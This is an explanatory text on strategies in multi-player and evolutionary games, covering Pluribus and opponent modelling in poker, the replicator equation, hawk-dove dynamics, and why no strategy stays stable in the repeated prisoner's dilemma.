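A strategy without a guarantee can still do well against the opponents it meets. In 2019, Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook presented Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit Texas hold'em that learned by playing against copies of itself. Carnegie Mellon reported that over 10,000 hands, Pluribus beat 13 professionals playing five at a time, each with more than $1 million in poker winnings. Two other professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of the program and also lost.

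Facebook AI said its goal for six-player poker was to beat strong humans in practice, and did not claim to have found an equilibrium. Pluribus's learning method is not guaranteed to reach one in such a game. Facebook AI also used the example of sellers choosing spots on a ring to explain why players who each compute an equilibrium may not end up in one together.

There are plausible reasons why this approach works better in poker than in the voting game. Most players fold early in a six-player hand, so many large pots come down to two people, which is close to the case where equilibrium play is safe. The rules also forbid opponents from colluding. Ge and colleagues add a reason that applies to any large pool of players. Suppose a player's *n* − 1 opponents are drawn at random from a pool of *N*, and payoffs lie between −1 and 1. The player's expected payoff then differs by at most 2(*n* −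 2)²/*N* from what it would be against *n* − 1 copies of the pool's average player. For six seats and a pool of 1,000, that is 0.032.

That makes the opponents similar to one another but not to the program. Later systems for mahjong and Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of alliances, therefore began by imitating human players and then improved through self-play. Ge and colleagues tested simplified versions of these training methods on two small games. In the voting game, the opponents picked 1 slightly more often than 0, 51% of the time. Self-play, with or without imitation first, settled on 0 in about half of the runs, and in those runs it lost about 0.01 a round. A learner that responded to the opponents' actual play always settled on 1 and won about 0.01 a round. Ge and colleagues designed the other game, which had 30 players, to mislead self-play. Every version of self-play lost an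 average of 12.67 a round in it, while the other learner won 1.

These tests show that self-play does not always work. They are less informative about poker because they use games designed to expose self-play's weakness and leave out the planning ahead that Pluribus did during each hand.

The evidence from small poker games is more favorable to equilibrium strategies. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (Ganzfried, 2018) reported that an exact equilibrium strategy defeated a variety of realistic opponents. Four years later, Ganzfried and colleagues entered three exact equilibrium strategies in a standard three-player Kuhn poker competition with ten programs that students had written for a class. The equilibrium strategies came second, third and sixth, and the winning program modelled its opponents.

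### Learning about several opponents at once

The winning program in that experiment used Bayes' rule, with two complications that a two-player game doesn't have. An opponent may play differently in each of the three seats, so the program needs six models, three for each opponent. Opponents also show their cards only if the hand ends in a comparison, so the program must estimate both opponents' strategies together from each hand.

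For each model, the program drew ten possible strategies at random around an equilibrium strategy, which gave 100 combinations for every pair of opponents. After each hand, it raised the probability of the combinations that made the observed play more likely. It played the equilibrium strategy for the first 100 hands of each 3,000-hand match, then switched to a best response.

The program won 48 thousandths of a chip a hand, compared with 37, 35 and 30 for the equilibrium strategies. The weakest student program lost 172. Almost any length of opening phase up to 200 hands gave the same result, so the program seems to have found weaknesses quickly.

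The choice of starting beliefs mattered far more. When Ganzfried and colleagues scattered the possible strategies around random play instead, the program lost 54 thousandths of a chip a hand and came second to last. With only ten samples for each model, probably none closely resembled a competent player, so the program was choosing best responses to strategies its opponents weren't using. The method also treats each opponent's strategy as fixed, although some of the student programs may have been adapting too.

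A good strategy can lose when it relies on a wrong model of the opponents. Sturtevant and Bowling tested this with three-player Spades, a card game in which players bid for the number of tricks they will win. Winning more tricks than the bid eventually brings a penalty. One type of player tried to win as many tricks as possible, and the other tried to avoid extra ones. Both types searched the whole game with every card visible, so they differed only in their aims and in what they assumed about their opponents.

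Two evenly matched types would each have won half of the games.

| Assumptions about the opponents | Games won by the type that avoids extra tricks |
|---|---|
| Both types right | 74.7% |
| Only the type that avoids extra tricks right | 59.0% |
| Only the type that maximises tricks right | 53.5% |
| Both types wrong | 44.0% |

Sturtevant and Bowling's remedy was soft-maxⁿ, an algorithm that assumes less about opponents. It assumes only that they prefer making their bid to missing it. When this doesn't determine an opponent's move, the algorithm keeps all the possible outcomes instead of guessing one, so it can identify which of its own moves are safe.

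A player may do best to cooperate with some opponents at a table and exploit others. Vu, Powers and Shoham (2006), in *Learning against multiple opponents*, proposed a standard for such mixed groups, and Powers, Shoham and Vu (2007), in *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems*, set it out in full. The standard divides players into those using the learning algorithm, those of a type the algorithm was designed to meet, and everyone else. The algorithm's users must do as well together as they can against the known types, even if everyone else conspires against them. Each must also get at least what a player could guarantee alone.

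The standard applies only after an initial learning period, an exception Powers and colleagues include because of opponents like Grim. The algorithm only has to do as well as is still possible after the test, so it can meet the standard even if its users lost a great deal by testing.

One of their algorithms deals with opponents who choose actions with fixed probabilities. It works in stages:

1. Each user plays one action for a set number of rounds and then switches to another. Players whose frequencies stay the same are probably fixed types, and those whose frequencies change may be fellow users.
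2. The users work out the average effect of the fixed types, which leaves a smaller game among the remaining players.
3. They agree on a joint plan for that game by trying plans and moving towards the one with the most support.
4. If a supposed partner doesn't keep to the plan, the others stop counting on it. A user left with no partners plays for the guaranteed amount.

Powers and colleagues tested their algorithm on many kinds of game with payoffs between −1 and 1. When all the players used the same algorithm, theirs averaged 0.675 with three players and 0.559 with four, while the next best averaged 0.550 and 0.340. Against a mixture of opponents in four-player games, it averaged 0.272 after 200,000 rounds, compared with 0.230 for a leading alternative. It did worse when one player using it faced two opponents who both used some other algorithm, because it had no partner and often settled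 for its guaranteed payoff.

Learning takes much longer if the opponents react to earlier moves. Powers and colleagues extended the method to opponents who remember the last *k* rounds, but the learning period grows exponentially with *k*, since an opponent might do something unusual after only one particular sequence of moves. The Lemonade Stand tournament allowed only 100 rounds, so EA² used a short list of opponent types that could be identified quickly.

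## How the best strategy changes with the mix of players

EA² faced the same two rivals for 100 days. Over longer periods the rivals can change, because animals that do well leave more offspring and people copy those who succeed. As a successful strategy becomes more common, its users meet one another more often, and a different strategy may become the best response. Evolutionary game theory studies this feedback.

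### The replicator equation

A strategy's population share is the fraction of players who use it. Write *x*ᵢ for the share of strategy *i*, and suppose that players meet at random in a very large population. The expected payoff of strategy *i* is then

*F*ᵢ = *x*₁*u*(*i*, 1) + *x*₂*u*(*i*, 2) + …, added up over all strategies.

This is the same sum as for a player who is unsure of the opponent's type, with shares in place of probabilities. The average payoff in the population, *F̄*, is *x*₁*F*₁ + *x*₂*F*₂ + ….

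Suppose *N*ᵢ players use strategy *i*, and each produces offspring with the same strategy at a rate *b* + *F*ᵢ, where *b* is a background rate that has nothing to do with the game. The number of *i*-players then grows at the rate *b* + *F*ᵢ, and the whole population grows at the rate *b* + *F̄*. A share is a ratio, and a ratio's growth rate is the growth rate of its top minus that of its bottom. The background rate cancels, so *x*ᵢ grows at the rate *F*ᵢ − *F̄*. Multiplying by *x*ᵢ gives the change per unit of time:

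d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ(*F*ᵢ − *F̄*).

This is the replicator equation, which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker published in 1978. Because of the factor *x*ᵢ, a strategy nobody uses can never appear. Subtracting *F̄* keeps the shares adding up to 1, so a strategy that earns more than before can still lose share if the others improve faster.

Copying can produce the same equation without any births. *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* (Mertikopoulos and Viossat, 2022) gives three copying rules that do this. In one, a player who reconsiders meets another player at random and, if the other earns more, switches to the other's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference in earnings. Meetings between *i*-players and *j*-players occur in proportion to *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ, so the net flow from *j* to *i* is *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ(*F*ᵢ − *F*ⱼ). Summing over *j* gives *x*ᵢ(*F*ᵢ − *F̄*).

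Many simulations use separate generations instead of continuous time. Each strategy's share in the next generation is its current share times *F*ᵢ/*F̄*, a rule the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls proportional fitness.

### Tit for Tat against Always Defect

Suppose a share *x* of the population plays Tit for Tat, the rest play Always Defect, and δ is 0.9. From the payoff table for these strategies, the expected totals per match are:

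- Tit for Tat: 30*x* + 9(1 − *x*) = 9 + 21*x*
- Always Defect: 14*x* + 10(1 − *x*) = 10 + 4*x*

A player who was unsure whether the opponent was Grim faced the same two formulas, so the better strategy again switches at *x* = 1/17, or about 5.9%. That player's probability was a belief that stayed put, but in a population the players' success changes *x*. With only two strategies the replicator equation becomes

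d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(17*x* − 1),

which is negative below 1/17 and positive above it.

| Share playing Tit for Tat | Tit for Tat earns | Always Defect earns | Tit for Tat's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.05 | 10.20 | falls |
| 6% | 10.26 | 10.24 | rises |
| 20% | 13.20 | 10.80 | rises |
| 50% | 19.50 | 12.00 | rises |

A population that starts with 5% Tit for Tat ends with everyone defecting, and one that starts with 6% ends with everyone playing Tit for Tat. At exactly 1/17 the two strategies earn the same, but even a tiny disturbance pushes the population toward one outcome or the other. The change is slow at first. Under the generation rule, a population that starts with 10% Tit for Tat takes ten generations to reach about 31%, but only six more to pass 90%.

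For δ above one half, the threshold is (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1). It falls from one third when δ is two thirds to about 0.5% when δ is 0.99, because the first-round loss matters less in long matches.

Non-random meetings can remove the threshold. If a tiny group of Tit for Tat players play a fraction *r* of their matches among themselves and the rest against defectors, they average 9 + 21*r*. Nearly all the defectors meet each other and earn 10. The group therefore grows if *r* is above 1/21, however small the group's share of the population. Karl Sigmund, a mathematician at the University of Vienna, makes the same point about clusters and families in Discover's *Forgiveness Math*.

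### Hawks and doves

When Tit for Tat competes with Always Defect, each strategy does better as it becomes more common. The reverse can happen in the hawk-dove game, which the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price analysed in 1973. Two animals compete for a prize. A hawk fights until it wins or is injured, and a dove retreats as soon as the other animal attacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* gives the payoffs for any prize and injury cost. With a prize of 2 and an injury cost of 4, two hawks each have an even chance of winning 2 or losing 4, an average of −1, and two doves share the prize.

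| | Meets a hawk | Meets a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

If a share *h* of the population are hawks, a hawk earns 2 − 3*h* on average and a dove earns 1 − *h*. These payoffs are equal when *h* is one half. With 20% hawks, a hawk earns 1.4 and a dove 0.8, so hawks increase. With 80% hawks, a hawk loses 0.4 and a dove gains 0.2, so hawks decrease. From any starting mix that contains both, the population moves to half hawks and half doves.

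As long as the prize *V* is smaller than the injury cost *C*, the final share of hawks is *V*/*C*. If the prize were 6 instead of 2, two fighting hawks would average 1 each, so playing hawk would be strictly dominant and doves would die out.

The population's average payoff is 1 − 2*h*², so it falls from 1 to 0.5 as hawks spread from almost none to half. In *Disc Game Dynamics*, Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues (2025) argue that biologists' occasional picture of evolution as a climb towards higher fitness fails whenever payoffs depend on shares, because the best strategy changes as the population does. In zero-sum games such as rock, paper, scissors, the shares may circle for ever without settling or improving by any fixed measure.

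### Nowak and Sigmund's hundred strategies

A population with only two strategies cannot show how cooperation might start among many kinds of player. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied a more varied population in *Tit for tat in heterogeneous populations* (1992). Each strategy has two probabilities, where *p* is the chance of cooperating after the opponent has cooperated and *q* is the chance of cooperating after the opponent has defected. Tit for Tat has *p* = 1 and *q* = 0, and Always Defect has 0 for both. To allow for mistakes, Nowak and Sigmund left out probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. They drew 100 strategies at random, started each at 1% of the population, and updated the shares each generation. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, and matches were so long that the first move did not matter.

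Most of these populations ended up with the strategy closest to Always Defect. Adding a strategy very close to Tit for Tat, at as little as 1% of the population, reversed the outcome. According to Discover, Nowak and Sigmund found this partly by accident. Generous strategies kept winning in their first runs because the random number generator Nowak had written was faulty and produced strategies like Tit for Tat too often. When Nowak corrected it, the defectors won every time, until he and Sigmund put a little Tit for Tat back in.

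In the runs with Tit for Tat, the strategies rose and fell in a regular order. Defectors spread first, because a random population contains many players who cooperate after being exploited. Against opponents whose *p* and *q* are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, Always Defect averages 3 points a round, Tit for Tat about 2.2 and Always Cooperate 1.5. The defectors held most of the population for about 100 generations, while Tit for Tat nearly died out. Once the forgiving players were gone, the defectors had nobody to exploit and earned little more than 1 point a round from one another. Tit for Tat then recovered and drove them out. By about generation 300, a more generous version had replaced it.

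Long-run average payoffs per round for three of the strategies show why the order matters. Each intended move has a 1% chance of coming out wrong, and Generous Tit for Tat forgives a third of defections.

| | Always Defect | Tit for Tat | Generous Tit for Tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Defect | 1.03 | 1.07 | 2.35 |
| Tit for Tat | 1.02 | 2.25 | 2.97 |
| Generous Tit for Tat | 0.70 | 2.92 | 2.97 |

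Tit for Tat loses almost nothing to defectors and gains 1.2 points a round when it meets another Tit for Tat player instead, so it can start growing among defectors from a share of only about 0.8%. Generous Tit for Tat would need about 35% because it keeps forgiving defectors. Once the defectors have gone, however, Tit for Tat does worse than the generous version because it retaliates after mistakes. Sigmund compares Tit for Tat to a police force, adding that "it's good to have police but not to be police". Tit for Tat earns 2.25 against itself, while the generous version earns 2.92 against Tit for Tat. The generous version still leads by about a thousandth of a point when nearly everyone has adopted it.

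A generous strategy can be exploited if it forgives too often. Suppose an opponent always cooperates after cooperation and forgives a defection with probability *q*. A player who defects once gains 2 points in that round. If the player then returns to cooperation, the opponent retaliates with probability 1 − *q*, in which case the player loses 3 points. The single defection brings no net gain as long as 3(1 − *q*) is at least 2, so *q* can be at most one third. Defecting all the time earns 1 + 4*q* a round, which is less than the 3 points from mutual cooperation when *q* is below one half. The Swedish researcher Per Molander had calculated the lower limit, one third, in the 1980s, and Nowak and Sigmund's populations settled close to it.

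The simulation's results depend on the payoffs as well as on the starting mix. *Repeated PD game with stochastic reactive strategies*, a set of lecture notes, rebuilds the simulation with 225 evenly spaced strategies. With the standard payoffs, increasingly generous versions of Tit for Tat replace one another until they reach the limit. With other payoffs and a low rate of mutation that keeps rare strategies from vanishing, several strategies can coexist, or Tit for Tat can fail to hold back the defectors.

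### When evolution removes dominated strategies

None of the strategies in these populations is dominant in the formal sense. When one strategy strictly dominates another, the replicator equation eliminates the dominated one if every strategy is present at the start. *Deterministic monotone dynamics and dominated strategies* (Viossat, 2011) gives a short proof. Suppose strategy *j* strictly dominates strategy *i*. The growth rate of *x*ᵢ is *F*ᵢ − *F̄* and that of *x*ⱼ is *F*ⱼ − *F̄*, so the ratio *x*ᵢ/*x*ⱼ grows at the rate *F*ᵢ − *F*ⱼ. This rate is at most −ε for every mix, for some fixed ε > 0. The ratio therefore shrinks at least as fast as e^(−ε*t*), and since *x*ⱼ cannot exceed 1, *x*ᵢ tends to zero.

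In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, defecting always earns at least 1 point more than cooperating, so ε is 1. Even if 99% of the players cooperate at first, fewer than 1% do so after ten units of time.

The dominating strategy has to be present because players can't inherit or copy a strategy that nobody uses, so a population made up only of cooperators stays that way. The dominance also has to be strict. For example, Tit for Tat only weakly dominates Always Cooperate when the only other strategy is Always Defect. If Tit for Tat drives out the defectors, it loses its advantage over Always Cooperate, and some of the unconditional cooperators remain indefinitely.

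In continuous time, the proof also covers strategies dominated only by a mixture. This result can fail when generations are separate. Suppose a strategy called Top earns 4 and 1 in alternate generations, Bottom earns 1 and 4, and Middle always earns 2.4. A coin toss between Top and Bottom averages 2.5 in every generation, so it strictly dominates Middle. But ignoring the division by the population average, two generations multiply the shares of Top and Bottom by 4 × 1 = 4 and Middle's by 2.4 × 2.4 = 5.76, so Middle takes over. The result holds again if shares change by smaller proportions each generation. If every player gets 10 extra points from outside the game each generation, the multipliers are 14 × 11 = 154 for Top and Bottom and 12.4 × 12.4 = 153.76 for Middle, and Middle slowly disappears.

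Other updating rules also remove any strategy that another single strategy strictly dominates, provided they always give the higher-earning of two strategies the higher growth rate. Removing strategies that only a mixture dominates requires a stronger property, which Hofbauer and Weibull (1996) call convex monotonicity. It requires that whenever a mixture earns more than a single strategy, the average growth rate of the strategies in the mixture is higher too. *Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies* proves that this property is sufficient and essentially necessary for removing such strategies.

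### How a dominated strategy survives

These results may look like a guarantee that players who learn from experience will eventually stop using bad strategies. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011), in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*, proved that the guarantee fails for a large class of plausible rules. For any rule that meets four conditions, there is a game in which a strictly dominated strategy survives from most starting mixes:

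- Small changes in payoffs or shares cause only small changes in how the population moves.
- Whenever the shares are changing, higher payoffs go with faster growth overall.
- The population comes to rest only at a Nash equilibrium.
- If the population is not in equilibrium and an unused strategy is a best response, some players take it up.

The replicator equation fails the last two conditions because players cannot copy a strategy that no one is using. A rule under which players nearly always copy others but occasionally try a strategy directly can satisfy all four conditions.

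The simplest construction starts from a version of rock, paper, scissors in which a loss subtracts more points than a win adds. Under many rules for how players switch strategies, the population never settles, and rock, paper and scissors become common in turn. Hofbauer and Sandholm add a fourth strategy, a "twin" that earns the same as scissors against every strategy. They then lower the twin's payoff slightly in every match, so that scissors strictly dominates it.

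Suppose that scissors currently does well, that 30% of the population plays it and that 1% plays the twin. Under a copying rule like the one behind the replicator equation, a paper player who reconsiders is thirty times as likely to meet a scissors player as a twin player, so few players switch to the twin. Suppose instead that paper players pick one of the four strategies at random and switch with a probability proportional to the gain. They are as likely to consider the twin as scissors, and the gains are nearly equal, so the twin attracts almost as many new players as scissors does, or nearly thirty times as many relative to its size.

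Scissors is slightly better than the twin, but the gain is so small that only a few twin players later notice it and switch. Each time the cycle comes round, more players switch from paper to the twin. Under the families of rules that treat all strategies alike, the twin's share repeatedly rises above one sixth of the population, however long the process runs. For the wider class of rules that satisfies the four conditions, Hofbauer and Sandholm proved only that the share stays above some positive level. They also found numerically that a dominated strategy can keep a substantial share even when its disadvantage is not small.

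The twin survives only because the shares of players using each strategy keep changing. If the shares converged, payoffs would become constant, and players would have time to find the better strategy and abandon the twin. The effect is therefore unlikely to appear in games with steady payoffs.

Under best-response updating, anyone who reconsiders switches to the best strategy available at that moment. This does eliminate dominated strategies, but it requires players to respond sharply to even the smallest payoff differences. Players who knew that the twin was dominated would presumably avoid it. Hofbauer and Sandholm accept this, but doubt that people can recognise dominated strategies in large, complicated games, where they are most likely to rely on rules of thumb. That reply seems fair for choosing a route through city traffic, but weaker for a game with four strategies.

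Dominated strategies can also survive when players only copy others and never try strategies from a list. Mertikopoulos and Viossat show that this can happen if the copying favours rare strategies. Suppose a player looks at three others, sees two playing scissors and one playing the twin, and tosses a coin between the two strategies. The twin then has a one-half chance of being considered instead of one third. If players also copy whatever seems successful without comparing it with their own results, a dominated strategy can survive without a cycle, even in a game with only two strategies. This is because two identical strategies would drift towards equal shares under such a rule, and a small penalty on one of them moves the resting point only slightly. Copying that favours common strategies can also protect a dominated strategy. Several models of conformist copying allow cooperation to survive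 in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is dominant.

### What it takes to dominate a population

A claim that a strategy "dominates a population" is therefore incomplete without the starting mix and the updating rule. With δ at 0.9, Tit for Tat dominates a population of defectors if it starts at 6% and disappears if it starts at 5%. The updating rule can matter as much. For example, the twin of scissors dies out under the replicator equation but persists when players try strategies from a list.

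Which strategy does best also depends on who plays whom. Nowak and Robert May placed players on a square grid, where each played the prisoner's dilemma only with neighbours and then copied the most successful player nearby. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows runs with several sets of payoffs. When a defector earned 2.8 from a cooperator and two cooperators earned 1.1 each, defection quickly took over, as the replicator equation predicts. When the defector's payoff fell to 1.2, groups of cooperators survived beside defectors, and small patches switched back and forth between cooperation and defection. At 1.61, with slightly lower payoffs for the other outcomes, the two strategies invaded each other's territory indefinitely. In all three cases, defecting was the dominant choice in a single round.

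The available strategies also affect the result. Nowak and Sigmund later ran simulations in which players could respond to their own last move as well as the opponent's, and random newcomers entered every hundred generations. After ten million generations, 90% of the runs had reached steady cooperation, but strategies like Tit for Tat and its generous version accounted for fewer than one in twelve of those. In most of the other cooperative runs, the winner was win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move after earning 3 or 5 points and changes it after earning 0 or 1. This strategy could not have appeared in the 1992 runs, because players there remembered only the opponent's last move.

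## Why no strategy stays in place when new ones keep appearing

A simulation with a fixed list of strategies can make one of them look secure because it leaves out the newcomers that would displace it. Game theorists have therefore studied the repeated prisoner's dilemma when mutation or experiment can introduce any strategy. In that setting, no strategy would hold its place if matches are long enough.

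### Degrees of stability

Suppose nearly everyone in a very large population uses strategy *s*, and a small share ε uses another strategy, *t*. If players meet at random, their expected payoffs are:

- users of *s*: (1 − ε)*u*(*s*, *s*) + ε*u*(*s*, *t*)
- newcomers: (1 − ε)*u*(*t*, *s*) + ε*u*(*t*, *t*)

Maynard Smith and Price called *s* evolutionarily stable if its users earn more than any newcomers whose share is small enough. Most matches are against *s*, so *s* passes the test if, for every other strategy *t*, either

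*u*(*s*, *s*) > *u*(*t*, *s*), or *u*(*s*, *s*) = *u*(*t*, *s*) and *u*(*s*, *t*) > *u*(*t*, *t*).

Defecting is evolutionarily stable in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, because a rare cooperator earns 0 among defectors who earn 1 from each other.

A neutrally stable strategy must meet the same condition, except that the last comparison may be a tie, so newcomers may do as well as the established strategy but never better. A newcomer that ties in both comparisons is called neutral. Selection neither spreads nor removes it, so its share rises and falls by chance, which biologists call drift.

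Axelrod used a weaker test, which he called collective stability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stability Concepts in Evolutionary Games*, it requires only that *u*(*s*, *s*) is at least *u*(*t*, *s*) for every *t*, so everyone using *s* is a Nash equilibrium.

Neutral newcomers gain nothing themselves, but they may create an opening for a third strategy. The economist Matthijs van Veelen used this possibility to define a further test in *Robustness against indirect invasions* (2012). An indirect invasion is a chain of newcomers in which each is neutral against the one before, until the last has an advantage. A strategy is robust against indirect invasion if no such chain starts from it and no newcomer can invade it directly. Every evolutionarily stable strategy is robust, and every robust strategy is neutrally stable.

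### Instructions that nobody uses

Tit for Tat is neutrally stable when δ is 0.9. No strategy can earn more than 30 against it, and any that earns 30 must cooperate with it in every round. But Tit for Tat is not evolutionarily stable, because Always Cooperate also earns 30 against Tit for Tat and against itself.

The same problem affects every strategy that does not randomise. Two players using the same strategy produce a single sequence of moves, so the strategy's instructions for all other sequences go unused. A newcomer that differs only in an unused instruction will play and earn exactly the same as the established players. Reinhard Selten and Peter Hammerstein pointed this out for Tit for Tat in 1984, using the newcomer Tit for Two Tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row.

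Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum went further in 1987 by allowing several kinds of newcomer at once. Their condition for stability requires that any newcomer that ties with the established strategy do no better than the established strategy against any third strategy. They showed that no deterministic strategy can meet this condition if the future matters enough. Suppose most players use Tit for Tat, a few use Tit for Two Tats, and a few use Suspicious Tit for Tat, which defects in the first round and then copies the opponent. Against Suspicious Tit for Tat, Tit for Tat retaliates after the opening defection, and the two players take turns exploiting each other, which earns Tit for Tat 23.7. Tit for Two Tats does not retaliate and earns 27. It therefore becomes more common relative to Tit for Tat, although the two earn the same from each other. Later work extended the result to mixtures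 of strategies and to strategies that randomise.

### From cooperation to defection

Ties would be harmless if the population stayed cooperative whichever strategy it used. But suppose drift has raised the share of Always Cooperate in a Tit for Tat population to *y*. Both strategies still earn 30. A rare defector earns 14 against Tit for Tat and 50 against Always Cooperate, for an average of

14(1 − *y*) + 50*y* = 14 + 36*y*,

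which is above 30 when *y* is above 4/9.

Defectors can spread once Always Cooperate's share of the population passes 4/9, but they may not take over. They hurt Always Cooperate more than Tit for Tat, so the remaining cooperators become harder to exploit. Under the replicator equation, a tiny group of defectors takes over the whole population only if Always Cooperate's share was above 8/9 when they arrived. If it was two thirds, the defectors grow to about 40% of the population and then die out, leaving Always Cooperate with about 16%. Drift can then raise that share again.

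If *x* is Tit for Tat's share and *y* is Always Cooperate's, cooperation recovers when 17*x* − *y* is above 1 and collapses when it is below 1. With no Always Cooperate players, the threshold for Tit for Tat's share is 1/17, as in the contest between Tit for Tat and Always Defect.

### From defection to cooperation

A population of defectors is open to indirect invasion too. Suspicious Tit for Tat never sees a cooperative move among defectors, so it defects throughout and is neutral. García and van Veelen pair it with a second newcomer, Cooperate-Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies the opponent. With δ at 0.9, the row player's expected totals are:

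| | Always Defect | Suspicious Tit for Tat | Cooperate-Tit-for-Tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Defect | 10 | 10 | 17.6 |
| Suspicious Tit for Tat | 10 | 10 | 32 |
| Cooperate-Tit-for-Tat | 8.1 | 27 | 30 |

Cooperate-Tit-for-Tat earns 8.1 a match among pure defectors, who earn 10, so it can't spread. Once Suspicious Tit for Tat has drifted to about 10% of the population, Cooperate-Tit-for-Tat earns more than 10 and can spread. Cooperation then continues, because a mix of about 89% Cooperate-Tit-for-Tat and 11% Suspicious Tit for Tat earns 29.7 a match, and a defector who joined it would earn 16.8. Ordinary Tit for Tat could also invade the defectors once Suspicious Tit for Tat had reached about 7%.

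### The general result

García and van Veelen proved in *In and out of equilibrium I* (2016) that when the probability of another round is high enough, no equilibrium is robust against indirect invasion.

1. Suppose *s* cooperates at least once when it plays a copy of itself. Let *t* repeat the moves that two *s* players would make, whatever its opponent does. Players using *s* and *t* all make the same moves against one another, so *t* is neutral. Always Defect earns 5 from *t* in every round where *t* cooperates and 1 in every other round, while two *t* players earn 3 and 1. Always Defect therefore has an advantage once *t* is common.
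2. Suppose *s* never cooperates with a copy of itself. Let *t* defect in the same way, except that it cooperates forever with anyone who cooperates in round one. Again *t* is neutral, because nobody makes the first cooperative move. A second newcomer that cooperates once and then always defects gets 5δ/(1 − δ) from *t*. Two *t* players get 1/(1 − δ) from each other, so the second newcomer has an advantage when δ is above one fifth.

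One fifth is also the value at which Always Defect stops being dominant. When δ is above one third, a second newcomer that keeps cooperating also has an advantage over *t*, so the path can lead to lasting cooperation.

Van Veelen and García (2012) use a version of the first argument in *In and out of equilibrium II*. The full theorem also covers finite mixtures of strategies and other games in which individual and collective interests conflict.

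The proof shows that a path out of every equilibrium exists, but mutation might almost never produce it. An earlier version of the paper, *In and out of equilibrium* (2010), raises this point and reports simulations in which populations regularly followed such paths. It also argues that populations should still be fairly cooperative and somewhat reciprocal on average.

### Simulations without a fixed list

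In *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, García and van Veelen describe how to test the theorem on a computer. They represent each strategy as a finite automaton, a list of states. Each state specifies a move and which state comes next, depending on whether the opponent cooperates or defects. Always Defect needs one state, and Tit for Tat needs two. The program sets no limit on the number of states, so the automata can approximate any deterministic strategy as closely as desired.

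Every player starts with Always Defect. In each generation, the program pairs players at random for one match, with δ at 0.75 and payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. It then forms the next generation by copying players with probability proportional to their payoffs. Each new player has a 1 in 10,000 chance of mutating, so a population of 1,024 produces about one mutant every ten generations. A mutation adds a state, deletes one, changes a move or changes which state follows.

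A single mutation can turn Tit for Tat into Always Cooperate, because the automaton only has to stay in its cooperative state after a defection. Turning Always Defect into Suspicious Tit for Tat takes several mutations. With these payoffs and this value of δ, defectors can invade a Tit for Tat population once Always Cooperate's share passes 5/9.

García and van Veelen had to distinguish real changes from the failed mutants that constantly appeared. They ranked the strategies in each generation by share and counted how many it took to cover 90% of the population. A population with 65% of one strategy, 30% of another and 5% of a third was classed as a mixture of the first two. They recorded a transition when this description of the population changed.

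They also needed to know whether each strategy was in equilibrium with itself. The number of possible rivals is infinite, so they calculated the best response directly. Let *V*(*i*) be the most an opponent can still earn when the automaton is in state *i*. Then

*V*(*i*) = the larger, over the opponent's two moves, of (payoff now) + δ*V*(next state).

The program starts with low guesses for these values and repeats the calculation until they settle. With the payoffs used earlier and δ at 0.9, the value is 30 when Tit for Tat is about to cooperate and 27 when it is about to retaliate. Tit for Tat earns 30 against itself, so nobody can gain by switching away from it.

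García and van Veelen counted a departure from equilibrium as a single indirect invasion if one or more neutral newcomers came first and a newcomer with an advantage followed. They put departures caused by a newcomer with a disadvantage in a separate category.

Populations of 512 and 1,024 both swung between cooperation and defection, and the larger one did so more smoothly. Large populations spent almost all their time at Nash equilibria. In the 2016 analysis, indirect invasions made up more than 80% of transitions once the population passed 500, and up to 100% in a population of 1,000. In smaller populations, a disadvantaged new strategy more often succeeds by chance.

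The percentages depend somewhat on the 90% cut-off. A much higher cut-off would record every failed mutant as a transition, and a cut-off of 50% would hide stable mixtures. The equilibrium check works only when one strategy has taken over the population, so the nature of some mixed states remains unknown. The cycles do not depend on these choices, because they are visible in the average payoffs.

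García and van Veelen conclude that more intelligent strategies would not end the cycles, because the theorem covers every deterministic strategy, including ones that no computer program could carry out. They think the way new strategies arise matters more, because it affects how often populations move into and out of cooperation.

### What mistakes change

The theorem assumes that players always carry out their intended moves. If any move may go wrong, every sequence of moves has some chance of occurring, so a newcomer can no longer differ only in instructions that are never used. Boyd argued in 1989 that a strategy can then be evolutionarily stable, provided it is strictly the best response to itself after every possible history. He found that this is true of Always Defect and of a modified Tit for Tat that accepts retaliation after its own mistakes.

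A small change to Grim gives another example. In this version, a player defects forever after either side defects, even if the defection was the player's own mistake. With δ at 0.9 and 1% of moves going wrong, two such players expect 26.9 points each. A player who instead intends to defect in the first round expects 14.4. Once punishment starts, cooperating only loses points. Any departure from the strategy therefore lowers a player's expected score, so the strategy is evolutionarily stable.

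Mistakes protect some cooperative strategies but make ordinary Tit for Tat easier to displace. After a mistake, two Tit for Tat players keep retaliating against each other, which gives Always Cooperate a direct advantage even without drift.

Mistakes do not single out one winner either, since Always Defect and modified Grim are both evolutionarily stable under the same conditions. Evolutionary stability also protects a strategy only when newcomers are all of one kind, their share is small enough, and the population is very large. When mistakes are rare, a newcomer that behaves differently only after a mistake loses very little, and in a finite population it can spread by chance almost as easily as a neutral one.

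### When complicated strategies cost more

Van Veelen and García studied this kind of near-tie by subtracting a small amount from a player's payoff for each state in its automaton. Tit for Tat has two states but never uses its punishing state when everyone plays Tit for Tat. Always Cooperate has only one state, so it earns slightly more and can invade directly. Always Defect also has only one state, and it becomes the only evolutionarily stable strategy.

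If there is any charge per state, however small, Always Defect drives out any single kind of newcomer that starts below a fixed share of the population. That share is about 11% when δ is 0.9 and cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. In theory, this makes defection safer than any cooperative strategy.

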